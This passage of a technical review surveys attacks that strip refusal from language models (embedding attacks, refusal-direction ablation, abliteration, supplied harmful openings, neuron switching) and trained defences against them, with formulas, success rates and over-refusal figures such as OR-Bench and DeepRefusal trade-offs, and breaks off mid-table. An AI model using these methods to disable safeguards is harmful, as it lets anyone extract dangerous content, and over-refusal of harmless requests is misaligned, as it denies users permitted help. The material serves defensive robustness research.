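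An embedding attack resembles a change at a middle layer in that the attacker sets vectors directly and needs access to the running model. There are important differences, though:

- **Where it acts.** A changed embedding passes through every layer, including all those with a circuit-breaking adapter. A change at layer 16 bypasses whatever the adapters in the earlier layers would have done to it, and can create activations that no input would produce.
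- **How much the attacker controls.** With 20 free positions and 4,096 numbers at each, the attacker sets 81,920 numbers, and can choose new ones for every request. The ablation attacks remove the same few directions from every request.
- **When it acts.** The attacker changes the embeddings of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer from ordinary tokens. Steering and ablation can alter the activations at every token of the answer as well.

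The 100% result therefore shows that a circuit-broken model can still produce the harmful content if it receives the right input, but not that a fixed change at a middle layer would work. The weakness is not specific to circuit breaking, since the same attack succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

Schwinn and Geisler call this threat "unrealistically strong" for testing proprietary models, whose users cannot set embeddings. They consider it relevant mostly to open models, and recommend the attack as a sanity check on claims of robustness. Zou and colleagues describe attacks on embeddings and internal representations as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". That description makes the new result harder to dismiss, because passing a weak version of a worst-case test does not show that a defence withstands the worst case. Zou and colleagues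 helped with the re-evaluation, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for this and for releasing their code and models. The conference version of Zou and colleagues' paper, from December 2024, still lists both kinds of attack among those that RR helps to resist.

### An outside audit and the replies to it

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the 2024 audit of the released Llama-3 model, raised a different concern, that the model might be robust partly because it refuses too much. After readers questioned why the audit's figures looked so much worse than those of Zou and colleagues, one of the auditors tested five models on two sets of harmless requests. The requests in OR-Bench sound harmful, while those in WildChat, which Zou and colleagues had used, come from real users.

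| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 38.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The two sets of figures are compatible because the tests measure different things. The auditor read the WildChat refusals and concluded that most had little to do with harm. For instance, Claude declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters. OR-Bench focuses on requests near the line between harmless and harmful, and the circuit-broken model refused these far more often than any other model did.

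The auditor suspected that the model was reacting to alarming words. It refused a request for help with Covid when the writer added that they did not want to break the law. A commenter replied that this could be only part of the explanation, since the model also refused a veiled threat against a boss and harmful requests in French. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with refusing such oddly worded requests. The auditor answered that what a developer wants a model to refuse and how reliably the model refuses it are separate matters, but that a more cautious model will look more robust in tests. This affects the results for prompt attacks most, because an attacker who removes the refusal direction also removes much of the benefit of extra caution, so the remaining robustness comes mainly from rerouting.

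The auditors also reported two successful attacks. In one, they supplied an unusual opening for the model's answer, and the fourth opening they tried worked. They called this a moderate vulnerability, but a reader objected that they had tuned and tested the attack on the same single request. One of the auditors replied that they chose the label because a working opening was so easy to find. Another commenter argued that a single case can be informative because a defence should be judged by its worst case. The first reader preferred to measure how much extra work a defence creates for attackers, and said that needing four times as many attempts would be a strong result for circuit breaking.

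The other attack used the model's internal activations to choose the words of a prompt. The auditors said it broke the model easily, even when they required the prompt to read fluently, but their summary gives no success rate. The finished attack was ordinary text and did not change any activations directly. Someone with the weights can therefore find prompts that get past the defence, and those prompts might also work for users who can only send text. A commenter noted that someone had jailbroken Cygnet, the more heavily defended model from Zou and colleagues' paper, in three hours. The auditors still considered circuit breaking a major step forward and thought it generalised better than most defences they had seen.

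### Single-direction, multi-direction and unrestricted attackers

Attacks that removed one direction from the circuit-broken Mistral-7B had success rates of only 5.03% and 8.80% in the two studies by Piras and colleagues. Other circuit-broken models shouldn't be expected to resist as well, because Truong's versions readily lost their refusal, and Xie and colleagues' findings on transferred directions also give reason for caution. Undefended Llama-2 also withstood single-direction attacks, so this test can't distinguish a good defence from a refusal direction that is hard to find.

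Circuit breaking lost some of its effect against an attacker who removed several directions, but it still stopped most requests. It lost more when the attacker also controlled how far the activations moved, so blocking more directions would not be enough by itself. A defence also has to work when an attacker pushes activations well into the region where the model normally answers, and developers need to test it with attacks tuned to the defended model.

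An attacker with unrestricted control of the embeddings succeeded every time, with or without circuit breakers. This test can expose inflated claims, but it can't be used to rank defences that all fail it. For a model with public weights, these results suggest that circuit breaking makes simple activation attacks less reliable and forces the attacker to do more work, but they don't justify relying on it to stop someone willing to do that work.

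## Training models to refuse while their activations are disturbed

Circuit breaking leaves a model's refusal mostly unchanged and acts only after refusal has failed. Other researchers have tried to make refusal itself harder to disable. During training, they disturb the model's activations much as an attacker would and reward the model for refusing anyway.

A simple score for how firmly a model refuses a harmful request is

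z = log p(refusal) − log p(harmful answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each text. If the refusal is 100 times as likely as the harmful answer, z is about 4.6. If an attack makes the harmful answer 10 times as likely as the refusal, z falls to about −2.3. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, use a score of this kind to state the goal of training:

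choose the weights θ that maximise the average, over harmful requests, of min_δ z(H + δ)

Here H stands for the activations on a request and δ for a disturbance added to them. The minimum corresponds to the most damaging disturbance within some limit, and training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even under that disturbance.

Finding the true minimum for every request at every training step would take too long, so researchers use disturbances that are faster to find and that they hope are nearly as damaging. A model trained this way learns to refuse under the disturbances used in training, but it may not refuse under others.

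### Searching for a harmful disturbance

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimiser to look for δ. ("Latent" refers to the model's internal activations.) Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The optimiser adjusts δ in small steps to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. With δ still in place, training then updates the weights to do the opposite.

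In the main experiments, the optimiser added a vector at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a limit on its length at each layer. It changed activations only at the request's tokens, not at the answer's.

Training a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed takes much less computation than training on adversarial text. On Llama-2 7B, it took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2, which searches for adversarial suffixes during training, took 6,558 times as much.

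On Llama-3-8B, attackers who supplied the opening words of the answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model. Refusal training alone cut this to 13.5%, and adding latent adversarial training cut it to 6.8%. Attacks using optimised suffixes succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% with latent adversarial training added. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

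The true success rates may be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge marked as successful were false positives. The Llama-3 model had also been trained against disturbances to its input embeddings, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to latent adversarial training.

All six attacks in these tests work through text, either in the prompt or at the start of the answer. Directional ablation differs from the training disturbances in two ways that could matter. It continues while the model writes its answer, and it removes the whole component along the refusal direction, however large that component is.

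Later tests by other researchers suggest that protection against text attacks doesn't reliably carry over to ablation. After Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training complied with 91.0% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original model (92.5%). Coalson and Hong got 51.5% in a similar test on Llama-3-8B, but 0% on Gemma-2 9B.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

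Yu and colleagues' method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training instead of searching for a disturbance. They argue that removing this direction is close to the worst disturbance an attacker could choose.

Part of Yu and colleagues' evidence comes from four kinds of prompt jailbreak on three models. The jailbreaks shifted activations largely opposite to the refusal direction, r. When the researchers reset the component along r to its average on plain harmful requests, all four attacks became largely ineffective. This result is open to the same doubt as the similar check on Gemma-2 9B described earlier.

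ReFAT's version of ablation has an extra term:

h′ = h − (h · r) r + m r

where m is the average of h · r over harmless prompts. If the activation is (3, 4), r is (1, 0) and m is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 4), whereas ordinary ablation gives (0, 4). The disturbed activation therefore looks like a harmless one along r. In small early experiments without this term, the model's performance dropped significantly.

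For each training batch, ReFAT re-estimates r from random samples of harmful and harmless instructions. It then ablates r on the harmful ones and trains the model to refuse them. Re-estimating makes sense because refusal may shift to another direction as the weights change. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT consistently reduced the success of several prompt attacks on three models and preserved the models' ability to answer questions. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

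DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, instead uses one refusal direction, chosen before training starts. It ablates that direction at random places:

h′ = h − Q·M·(h · r) r

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token in that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ablation happens only where both equal 1. With p = 0.5, that is about a quarter of the layer-token pairs. Layers without ablation can add the refusal signal back, so the model is trained to refuse when the signal is anywhere from slightly weakened to badly damaged.

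DeepRefusal also trains on examples in which 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through. The two parts of the training protect against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B without the harmful openings, it still resisted ablation (0.0% of attacks succeeded), but attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 83.7% of the time.

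In the main results, ablating a refusal direction measured on the defended model succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 92.5% without the defence, and 0.0% on Gemma-7B, down from 78.9%. The defence was much less effective on Llama-2 7B, where the attack still succeeded 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4%.

The choice of p had a large effect on Llama-3-8B:

| p | Share of places ablated | Success of refusal-direction ablation | Over-refusal |
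|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Training with a little ablation gave almost no protection against ablation afterwards, and raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 brought most of the improvement. (The result at p = 0.5 was 3.3% here but 0.2% in the main results, so repeated measurements evidently vary by a few points.) Above 0.5, the model refused many more harmless requests for little extra protection, the same trade-off as lowering the refusal threshold in the earlier example. At p = 0.5, the model kept most of its general ability, with accuracy on grade-school mathematics falling from 75.4% to 72.4%, though its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

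Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that directions estimated this way were unstable and often failed to control refusal, which could plausibly explain why the defense failed. Their version is not a full copy of ReFAT, so the result doesn't show that ReFAT itself would fail. Supplied openings also succeeded 76.2% of the time against this version, which suggests that its training went wrong more generally.

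To check that DeepRefusal doesn't protect just one direction, Xie and colleagues attacked the defended Llama-3-8B with directions found by three other methods. Two of the methods came from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal cones, and the third used the direction perpendicular to a linear boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The success rates were 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.3%. Xie and colleagues describe this as robustness to "multi-directional constructions", but each attack removed only one direction. None removed several directions together, which did far more damage to the circuit-broken Mistral-7B than removing one.

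### Simulating the weight edit

Abliteration edits a model's weights, so a developer can simulate the attack during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a method that does this, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART).

At intervals during training, ART estimates a refusal direction for each layer, edits that layer to remove it, and measures how much the edit helps the model predict harmful answers. It keeps the edit that helps most. Training then reduces the loss

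−log(CE + ε)

where CE is the edited model's prediction error on harmful answers and ε is a small constant. The loss falls as the error rises. Because of the logarithm, raising the error from 1 to 2 reduces the loss about as much as raising it from 10 to 20, which weakens the incentive to push the error ever higher. A second term keeps the unedited model accurate on safe responses.

The other methods train the disturbed model to refuse, while ART trains the edited model to be bad at writing harmful answers. ART also computes the needed weight change on the edited weights and applies it to the original ones. This ignores how the best edit changes as the weights do, so training takes less compute but is less exact.

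Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B, both alone and combined with TAR, a tamper-resistance method. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to prefer refusals afterwards. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Undefended | TAR | ART | TAR and ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | 99% | 83% | 65% | 67% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 76.6% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 43.0% |

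ART reduced the success of abliteration by about a third and did nothing against fine-tuning. The combination offered some protection against both, but abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests, which was no improvement on ART alone. A person with the weights could therefore still get harmful answers to most requests by using abliteration, which is well known and takes little compute.

These percentages are best compared only with others in the table. In another test of abliteration on a TAR-trained Llama-3.1-8B, with requests from the same benchmark but a different judge, the success rate was 26% instead of 83%. That test counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model complied. This rule favours the attack, so it can't explain the lower figure. The different judge probably explains part of the gap, and differences in the requests or the training may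 explain the rest.

On Gemma-3 1B, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%, and adding it to SEAM, another safeguard against fine-tuning, lowered it from 80% to 64%. ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5.0%.

Both the training and the attacks edited one layer at a time, so the results don't show how ART would fare against the version of abliteration that edits every layer. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and deliberately kept its training light. A more thorough version might do better.

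### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong call ordinary models fail-open because losing one direction in their activations is enough to make them comply. They train models to fail closed instead, so that the models keep refusing based on whatever part of the refusal signal is left.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal ablate one direction at a time, so a model could learn to rely on a second direction and become just as dependent on that one. Fail-closed alignment removes the new direction as well and trains again. It repeats the following steps, ten times in the main experiments:

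1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove this direction and all those found in earlier rounds from the activations.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while all of them are missing.

Coalson and Hong find each direction by starting from the difference in means and improving it with the optimisation method that Wollschläger and colleagues used to study refusal cones. They reject any candidate that is a combination of earlier directions.

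The directions may overlap, so removing them one at a time can bring back a component that was already removed. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4, 12) and the first two directions are r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating r₁ gives (0, 4, 12). Ablating r₂ from that gives (−1.92, 1.44, 12), which has a component along r₁ again.

The method avoids this by removing the span of the directions, meaning every vector that some combination of them can produce. It computes a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span, and then applies

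h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh measures how far h extends along each column of Q, and multiplying by Q turns those measurements into the vector to subtract. In the example, the columns can be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the result is (0, 0, 12), which has no component along r₁, r₂ or any mixture of them. With only one direction, the formula is the same as ordinary directional ablation.

During training, this removal applies at every layer and token when the model processes a harmful request. The safety loss is

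L_safe = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; directions removed)

where x is the harmful request, yₜ is token t of a refusal, and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives each word of the refusal a high probability despite the missing directions.

A model could reduce this loss by refusing everything. A second loss, on harmless requests, discourages that:

L_util = Σₜ KL(p_original ‖ p_new)

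KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token are from the original model's, and is zero when the two are identical. Nothing is removed from the activations here, because the aim is for the model to behave normally on harmless requests.

Training minimises L_safe + λ L_util, with λ = 1. In tests on Gemma-2 2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5% and the average success rate of four prompt attacks from 0.1% to 1.8%.

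Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful prompts from the dataset that Zou and colleagues built for circuit breaking. For nearly all the training examples, the model being trained wrote the refusals and harmless answers itself. On Gemma-2 2B, this lowered the attack success rate by 46.8% compared with training on ready-made answers. Coalson and Hong suggest that a model trained on another model's answers partly learns that model's style instead of a new way to refuse.

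Each weight update takes about two forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 11 for latent adversarial training and one for DeepRefusal.

### Results against prompt attacks

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of prompt attack. On average, the attacks succeeded least often against fail-closed alignment (1.64%), followed by latent adversarial training (2.08%) and DeepRefusal (3.25%).

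Fail-closed alignment did better than latent adversarial training by 0.44 percentage points, but the data don't establish which method is more robust to prompt attacks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 points in favour of fail-closed alignment to 0.002 points against it, and the p-value was 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons. Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models. The difference between fail-closed alignment and DeepRefusal was larger than chance would readily explain.

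Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage over latent adversarial training in everyday use. Its models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training, and scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 5.9. Part of the gap in compliance may come from the training data, which included 200 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The evaluation used other prompts from the same set.

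### Removing the ten training directions

In the key experiment, Coalson and Hong tested whether the trained model has several ways to refuse and can still refuse without some of them. They removed the first training direction from the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. The attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose from 0% to only 1%, or two prompts.

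For comparison, they trained another version of the model, removing only the newest direction in each round so the model could still use the earlier ones. When they removed this version's ten directions in the same way, the attack success rate rose steadily from 0% to 97%.

In each version, adding any one of five directions to the activations made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. With fail-closed training, three of those directions made it refuse more than 90%, compared with one in the other version. Counting the directions that could cause refusal would therefore have done little to predict the gap between 1% and 97%. As in the earlier threshold example, the outcome depended on whether the remaining signals were enough to cause refusal.

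This is good evidence that removing directions together during training teaches a model to keep refusing when they are removed together later. But the test closely matches the training. The last round of fail-closed training rewards the model for refusing with all ten directions missing, and the experiment then removes the same ten on new prompts. The comparison model never trained with more than one direction missing, so the test was less like its training.

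Of the ten directions, only the first five were clearly active on harmful prompts, with an average cosine similarity to the activations of 0.07 to 0.08. The last five had similarities close to zero, so removing them changed the activations very little. Coalson and Hong suggest that by the later rounds the model may have encoded refusal in some nonlinear way that a search for single directions does not find.

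### Directions chosen after training

An attacker can look for directions other than the developer's ten. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 4,086 remain after those ten directions are removed. In the three-number example, the activation (0, 0, 12) has lost both training directions, so a model that still refuses must be using the third number. An attacker who studies the finished model can target that number.

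The safety loss doesn't prevent this weakness. In each round, it rewards refusal only while the earlier directions are missing. No term keeps those directions strong enough to cause refusal by themselves, and no later round removes what the model learns in the final one. A model could in principle satisfy the loss by moving most of its refusal into the newest mechanism. The addition tests suggest that this didn't fully happen, since several earlier directions could still trigger refusal, but only a test can show whether they would be enough after a new attack.

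In a partial test described in the paper's appendix, Coalson and Hong computed two new refusal directions for each model, one by difference in means and one by optimisation, and removed them one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate after removing each direction, in that order. "Harmful openings" means refusal training on answers that start harmfully and then refuse, and "embedding training" means training against disturbances to the input embeddings.

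| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% / 63.5% | 92.0% / 93.0% | 91.0% / 93.0% | 60.0% / 44.0% | 75.4% |
| Harmful openings | 1.0% / 6.5% | 2.0% / 16.0% | 1.5% / 4.5% | 42.5% / 22.5% | 12.1% |
| Embedding training | 0.0% / 3.5% | 0.0% / 13.5% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 25.0% | 5.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0% / 3.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 22.4% |
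| DeepRefusal | 1.0% / 2.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.5% |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate, 2.5%, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the other defences. It kept the rate at or below 1.5% in seven of the eight tests.

The exception is Llama-3-8B, the model in the key experiment. Removing all ten training directions had raised its attack success rate to 1%, but removing one newly optimised direction raised it to 17.0%. The test with the training directions therefore overstated how well the model withstands the removal of a direction chosen afterwards. Under this new attack, it also did no better than the models trained on harmful openings (16.0%) or against embedding disturbances (13.5%).

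The figures for the other defences warrant some caution, because results for the same method can differ greatly between research groups. On Llama-3-8B with DeepRefusal, ablating the difference in means succeeded 16.0% of the time in this table, but 0.2% in the results Xie and colleagues reported. On Llama-2 7B, the rates were 1.0% in this table and 36.9% in theirs. For Llama-3-8B trained on harmful openings, they were 2.0% and 77.7%. The two groups used different training data, test prompts and procedures for choosing a direction, and any of these could have contributed to the discrepancies.

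Coalson and Hong did not test an attacker who finds several new directions on the finished model and removes them together. This is the most important gap in the evidence for fail-closed alignment, because how well a model resists the removal of one direction can be a poor guide to how well it resists the removal of several. Piras and colleagues showed this on the undefended Llama-2 7B.

In the closest test in the appendices, Coalson and Hong switched off neurons instead of directions. For each model, they looked for neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, and set their outputs to zero. Three of four undefended models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. Models with fail-closed alignment lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success first passed 85%. So an attacker can still remove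 refusal this way, but has to do more damage to the model's other abilities.

The defence's effectiveness also varied between models when attackers supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Fail-closed training never shows the model a harmful answer that has already begun, so it doesn't teach the model to stop partway through one. Anyone who runs the model can supply such an opening without having to find a refusal direction.

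## Defences that make the refusal direction hard to find

Training under ablation teaches a model to refuse even after an attacker has found and removed the refusal direction. A developer can also try to prevent the attacker from finding that direction. If a defence distorts the difference in means used to estimate the direction, but the model still refuses, the attacker may remove a direction that has little to do with refusal.

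### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the refusal direction r. They measure h · r at the end of each prompt and define

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

where the means and variances are those of h · r. If the means are 4 apart and both variances are 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. If the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the variances stay the same, it is 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the two groups overlap heavily. A model can't cheat by making all its activations smaller. Halving them reduces the gap from 4 to 2 and each variance from 1 to 0.25, so separability is still 4/0.5 = 8.

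Each training step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, and adjusts a low-rank adapter to reduce their separability. The training concentrates on these prompts because an attacker chooses which prompts to average, and a model that looked safe on a typical sample could still reveal a usable direction on a well-chosen one. There are about 10³⁷ ways to pick 64 prompts out of 128, but Brugere and colleagues show that when the prompts are ordered along one axis, the best 64 are always consecutive. Each group has 65 such runs, so there are only 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations to check. The training also re-estimates r at every step, as an attacker would, and can concentrate on the layers where separability is highest.

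A model could bring separability to zero by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but then it would no longer know what to refuse. The full loss therefore has three more terms:

loss = λ_d · (separability / its starting value) + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P

R is small when the model still gives the undefended model's refusals to harmful prompts, and C is small when it still gives the undefended model's answers to harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts that the undefended model handled wrongly, so that training doesn't copy its mistakes. P is small when the model refuses even after an opening such as "Sure, here is". The λs weight the terms.

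On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the average harm score under ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left MMLU accuracy at 78%.

### How a model can refuse when the averages agree

The behavioural terms force the model to keep distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while the separability term removes the gap in activations that normally separates them. Refusal must then depend on some other feature of the activations.

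A two-number example shows that this is possible. Suppose harmful prompts produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and harmless prompts produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives the attacker no direction to remove. A later layer can still separate the groups by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one.

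Although the refusal signal in this example is hidden, an attacker can still remove it. Deleting the first number turns both groups into an even mixture of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the model can no longer tell them apart. Subtracting averages would never lead the attacker to that deletion, but trying different deletions and checking whether the model complies would.

INSEP's formula can also make two groups look inseparable when they are not, because it measures separability only along the difference in their means. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently. The groups' averages differ by 3 in the first number, which has a variance of 100 in each group, and by 1 in the second, which has a variance of 0.01 in each. Separability along the difference in means is then about 0.06, which looks safe, but along the second number alone it is 1/0.02 = 50. A simple linear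 classifier that accounts for variance would easily separate the groups using the second number. Whether real INSEP models contain such directions has to be measured. Brugere and colleagues suggest reducing separability along several axes together, but have not yet tested this.

### Disguising the signal and repairing it later

Other methods change the refusal signal where the attacker is likely to look and correct for the change further up the stack.

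Truong calls his version AMRA, short for Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases. It edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning. For each layer that matters for refusal, it finds the main directions along which harmful and harmless outputs differ, and replaces each with a small random vector, the alias. With one direction r and alias a, a matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

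W′ = W + (a − r) rᵀW

Suppose W originally writes (3, 4, 0), with r = (1, 0, 0) and a = (0, 0, 0.2). The edited matrix writes (0, 4, 0.6), replacing the 3 along r with 0.6 along the alias. This change would normally disrupt later layers, so AMRA also edits the matrices that read from the residual stream until their outputs are close to the original ones. A component that used to read the first number might now read the third and multiply it by five to recover the 3.

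The alias still differs between harmful and harmless prompts, so comparing the averages for the two sets can in principle reveal it. Its small size presumably helps hide it, since the many other differences between the sets can outweigh it.

The table gives the same refusal score as Truong's test of circuit breaking, again using a refusal direction measured on each defended model. It also gives each model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics before any attack.

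| Model | Refusal score before attack | Refusal score after abliteration | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, undefended | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B with AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% |

On Llama, AMRA preserved about half of the refusal score that abliteration would otherwise have removed, with little loss of capability. On Gemma it preserved more, but abliteration still pushed the score below zero. The defence itself also reduced Gemma's mathematics accuracy by two-fifths and its MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%. Truong attributes these losses to the larger edit his search selected for Gemma, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. The harmful-answer rates he reports appear to come from models before abliteration, so it is unclear how many harmful requests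 the attacked models would answer.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a trained defence with a similar plan. An adapter in one layer reduces the difference between harmful and harmless activations where the attacker reads them, and a second adapter in the next layer restores the activations to roughly what they would have been. The first adapter reduces a measure like INSEP's, but one that divides by the variance over all dimensions instead of the variance along r. Each adapter is trained only on its own part of the loss, because otherwise restoring the activations could cancel the reduction in the difference.

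The test used an automated search for weight edits that stop refusal while changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts by no more than a set amount. After the best edit, the undefended models refused 16.25% of harmful requests and the defended ones refused 71.75%, averaged over four Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. Knowledge scores changed by at most about 0.2 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell by 3.9 points on the smallest model and did not fall on the other three.

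The defence can also make a model easier to attack. When the search could change behaviour only half as much, the undefended Qwen3-4B still refused 97% of requests, but the defended version refused 78%. The attack always estimated the refusal direction from differences in means, and *Bait-and-Recover* leaves open whether other estimation methods would find it despite the defence.

### Adding a strong false signal

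Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), the method of Muhamed and colleagues, uses the rewired neurons described earlier to add a larger signal beside the refusal signal. If a neuron's input extends a along the refusal direction, the neuron adds

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

to the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r, s and β are positive constants, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. Because of the square, a strong refusal signal produces a disproportionately large decoy.

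Suppose s and β are both 1, and harmful prompts extend 3 along r while harmless ones extend 0.5. The neuron adds about 8.6 along u on the harmful prompts and 0.2 on the harmless ones. The difference in means is then roughly 2.5 along r and 8.4 along u, so its cosine similarity with r is only 0.28.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that strong enough decoys keep this kind of overlap small. But a small overlap doesn't by itself preserve refusal, because an attacker who measures the difference in means at some point and removes it there leaves the two groups with equal averages in every direction, with or without a decoy. The benefit probably comes in later layers. Suppose the attacker has removed the decoy in an earlier layer, and a later layer then writes a new refusal signal of (3, 0). The attacker measured that later layer's direction on the intact model, where the decoy dominated, so removing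 it reduces the 3 by only about 0.2. This would fit the finding that decoys need to sit at or below the layers where refusal can be ablated.

DDO places the decoys using neurons that contribute little to the model's output. It then optimises the decoy directions while simulating the attack, so that ablation changes the model's output as little as possible. Other terms in the loss preserve refusals and ordinary answers. One of them acts on the first word of a refusal, because without it the model learned to begin "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switch to a refusal halfway through the sentence. The original weights stay frozen, and one run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

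On Llama-3-8B, DDO lowered the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Randomly chosen decoy directions lowered it only to 72.3%, so most of the protection comes from the optimisation. With DDO, the success rate on five other model families was between 0% and 8.0%. DDO also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8%, its conversation score from 7.89 to 7.38, and its compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous from 94.8% to 91.6%.

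Attackers who remove several directions are harder to defend against. With a fixed total strength B, the best a developer can do is give each of k decoy directions a strength of B/√k. If B is 8, one decoy can have a strength of 8, but four can have only 4 each. In one test of the version with a single kind of decoy response, attacks that removed one direction succeeded 4% of the time, and attacks that removed 16 succeeded 39% of the time. More varied decoys protected better against attacks that removed many directions but worse against attacks that removed one.

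### Changing how the model words its refusals

A developer can also try to avoid creating a concentrated refusal signal. Labunets traced that concentration to refusals that all begin with the same word. To test whether varied openings help, he fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B to refuse the same 40 chemistry questions, which it would normally answer, using from 1 to 16 different opening words. He compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions, because the refusal rate can fall further in a model that refuses more. Ablation reduced refusal by less in the models with more varied openings.

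Varied wording is easy to implement, since it only changes the training text. However, Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions, which an attacker would probably try against a signal spread over several. He measured only refusal and harmfulness, so it is unknown whether the defence reduces general ability. He thinks it is unlikely to be a complete defence.

For *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write long refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each has a neutral overview of the topic, followed by the refusal itself and an ethical reason for it. They fine-tuned three models on these "extended refusals" together with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. They then attacked each fine-tuned model by trying difference-in-means directions from many layers and token positions. They kept the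 direction that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusal after abliteration, original | Refusal after abliteration, extended refusals | MMLU before attack, original | MMLU before attack, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
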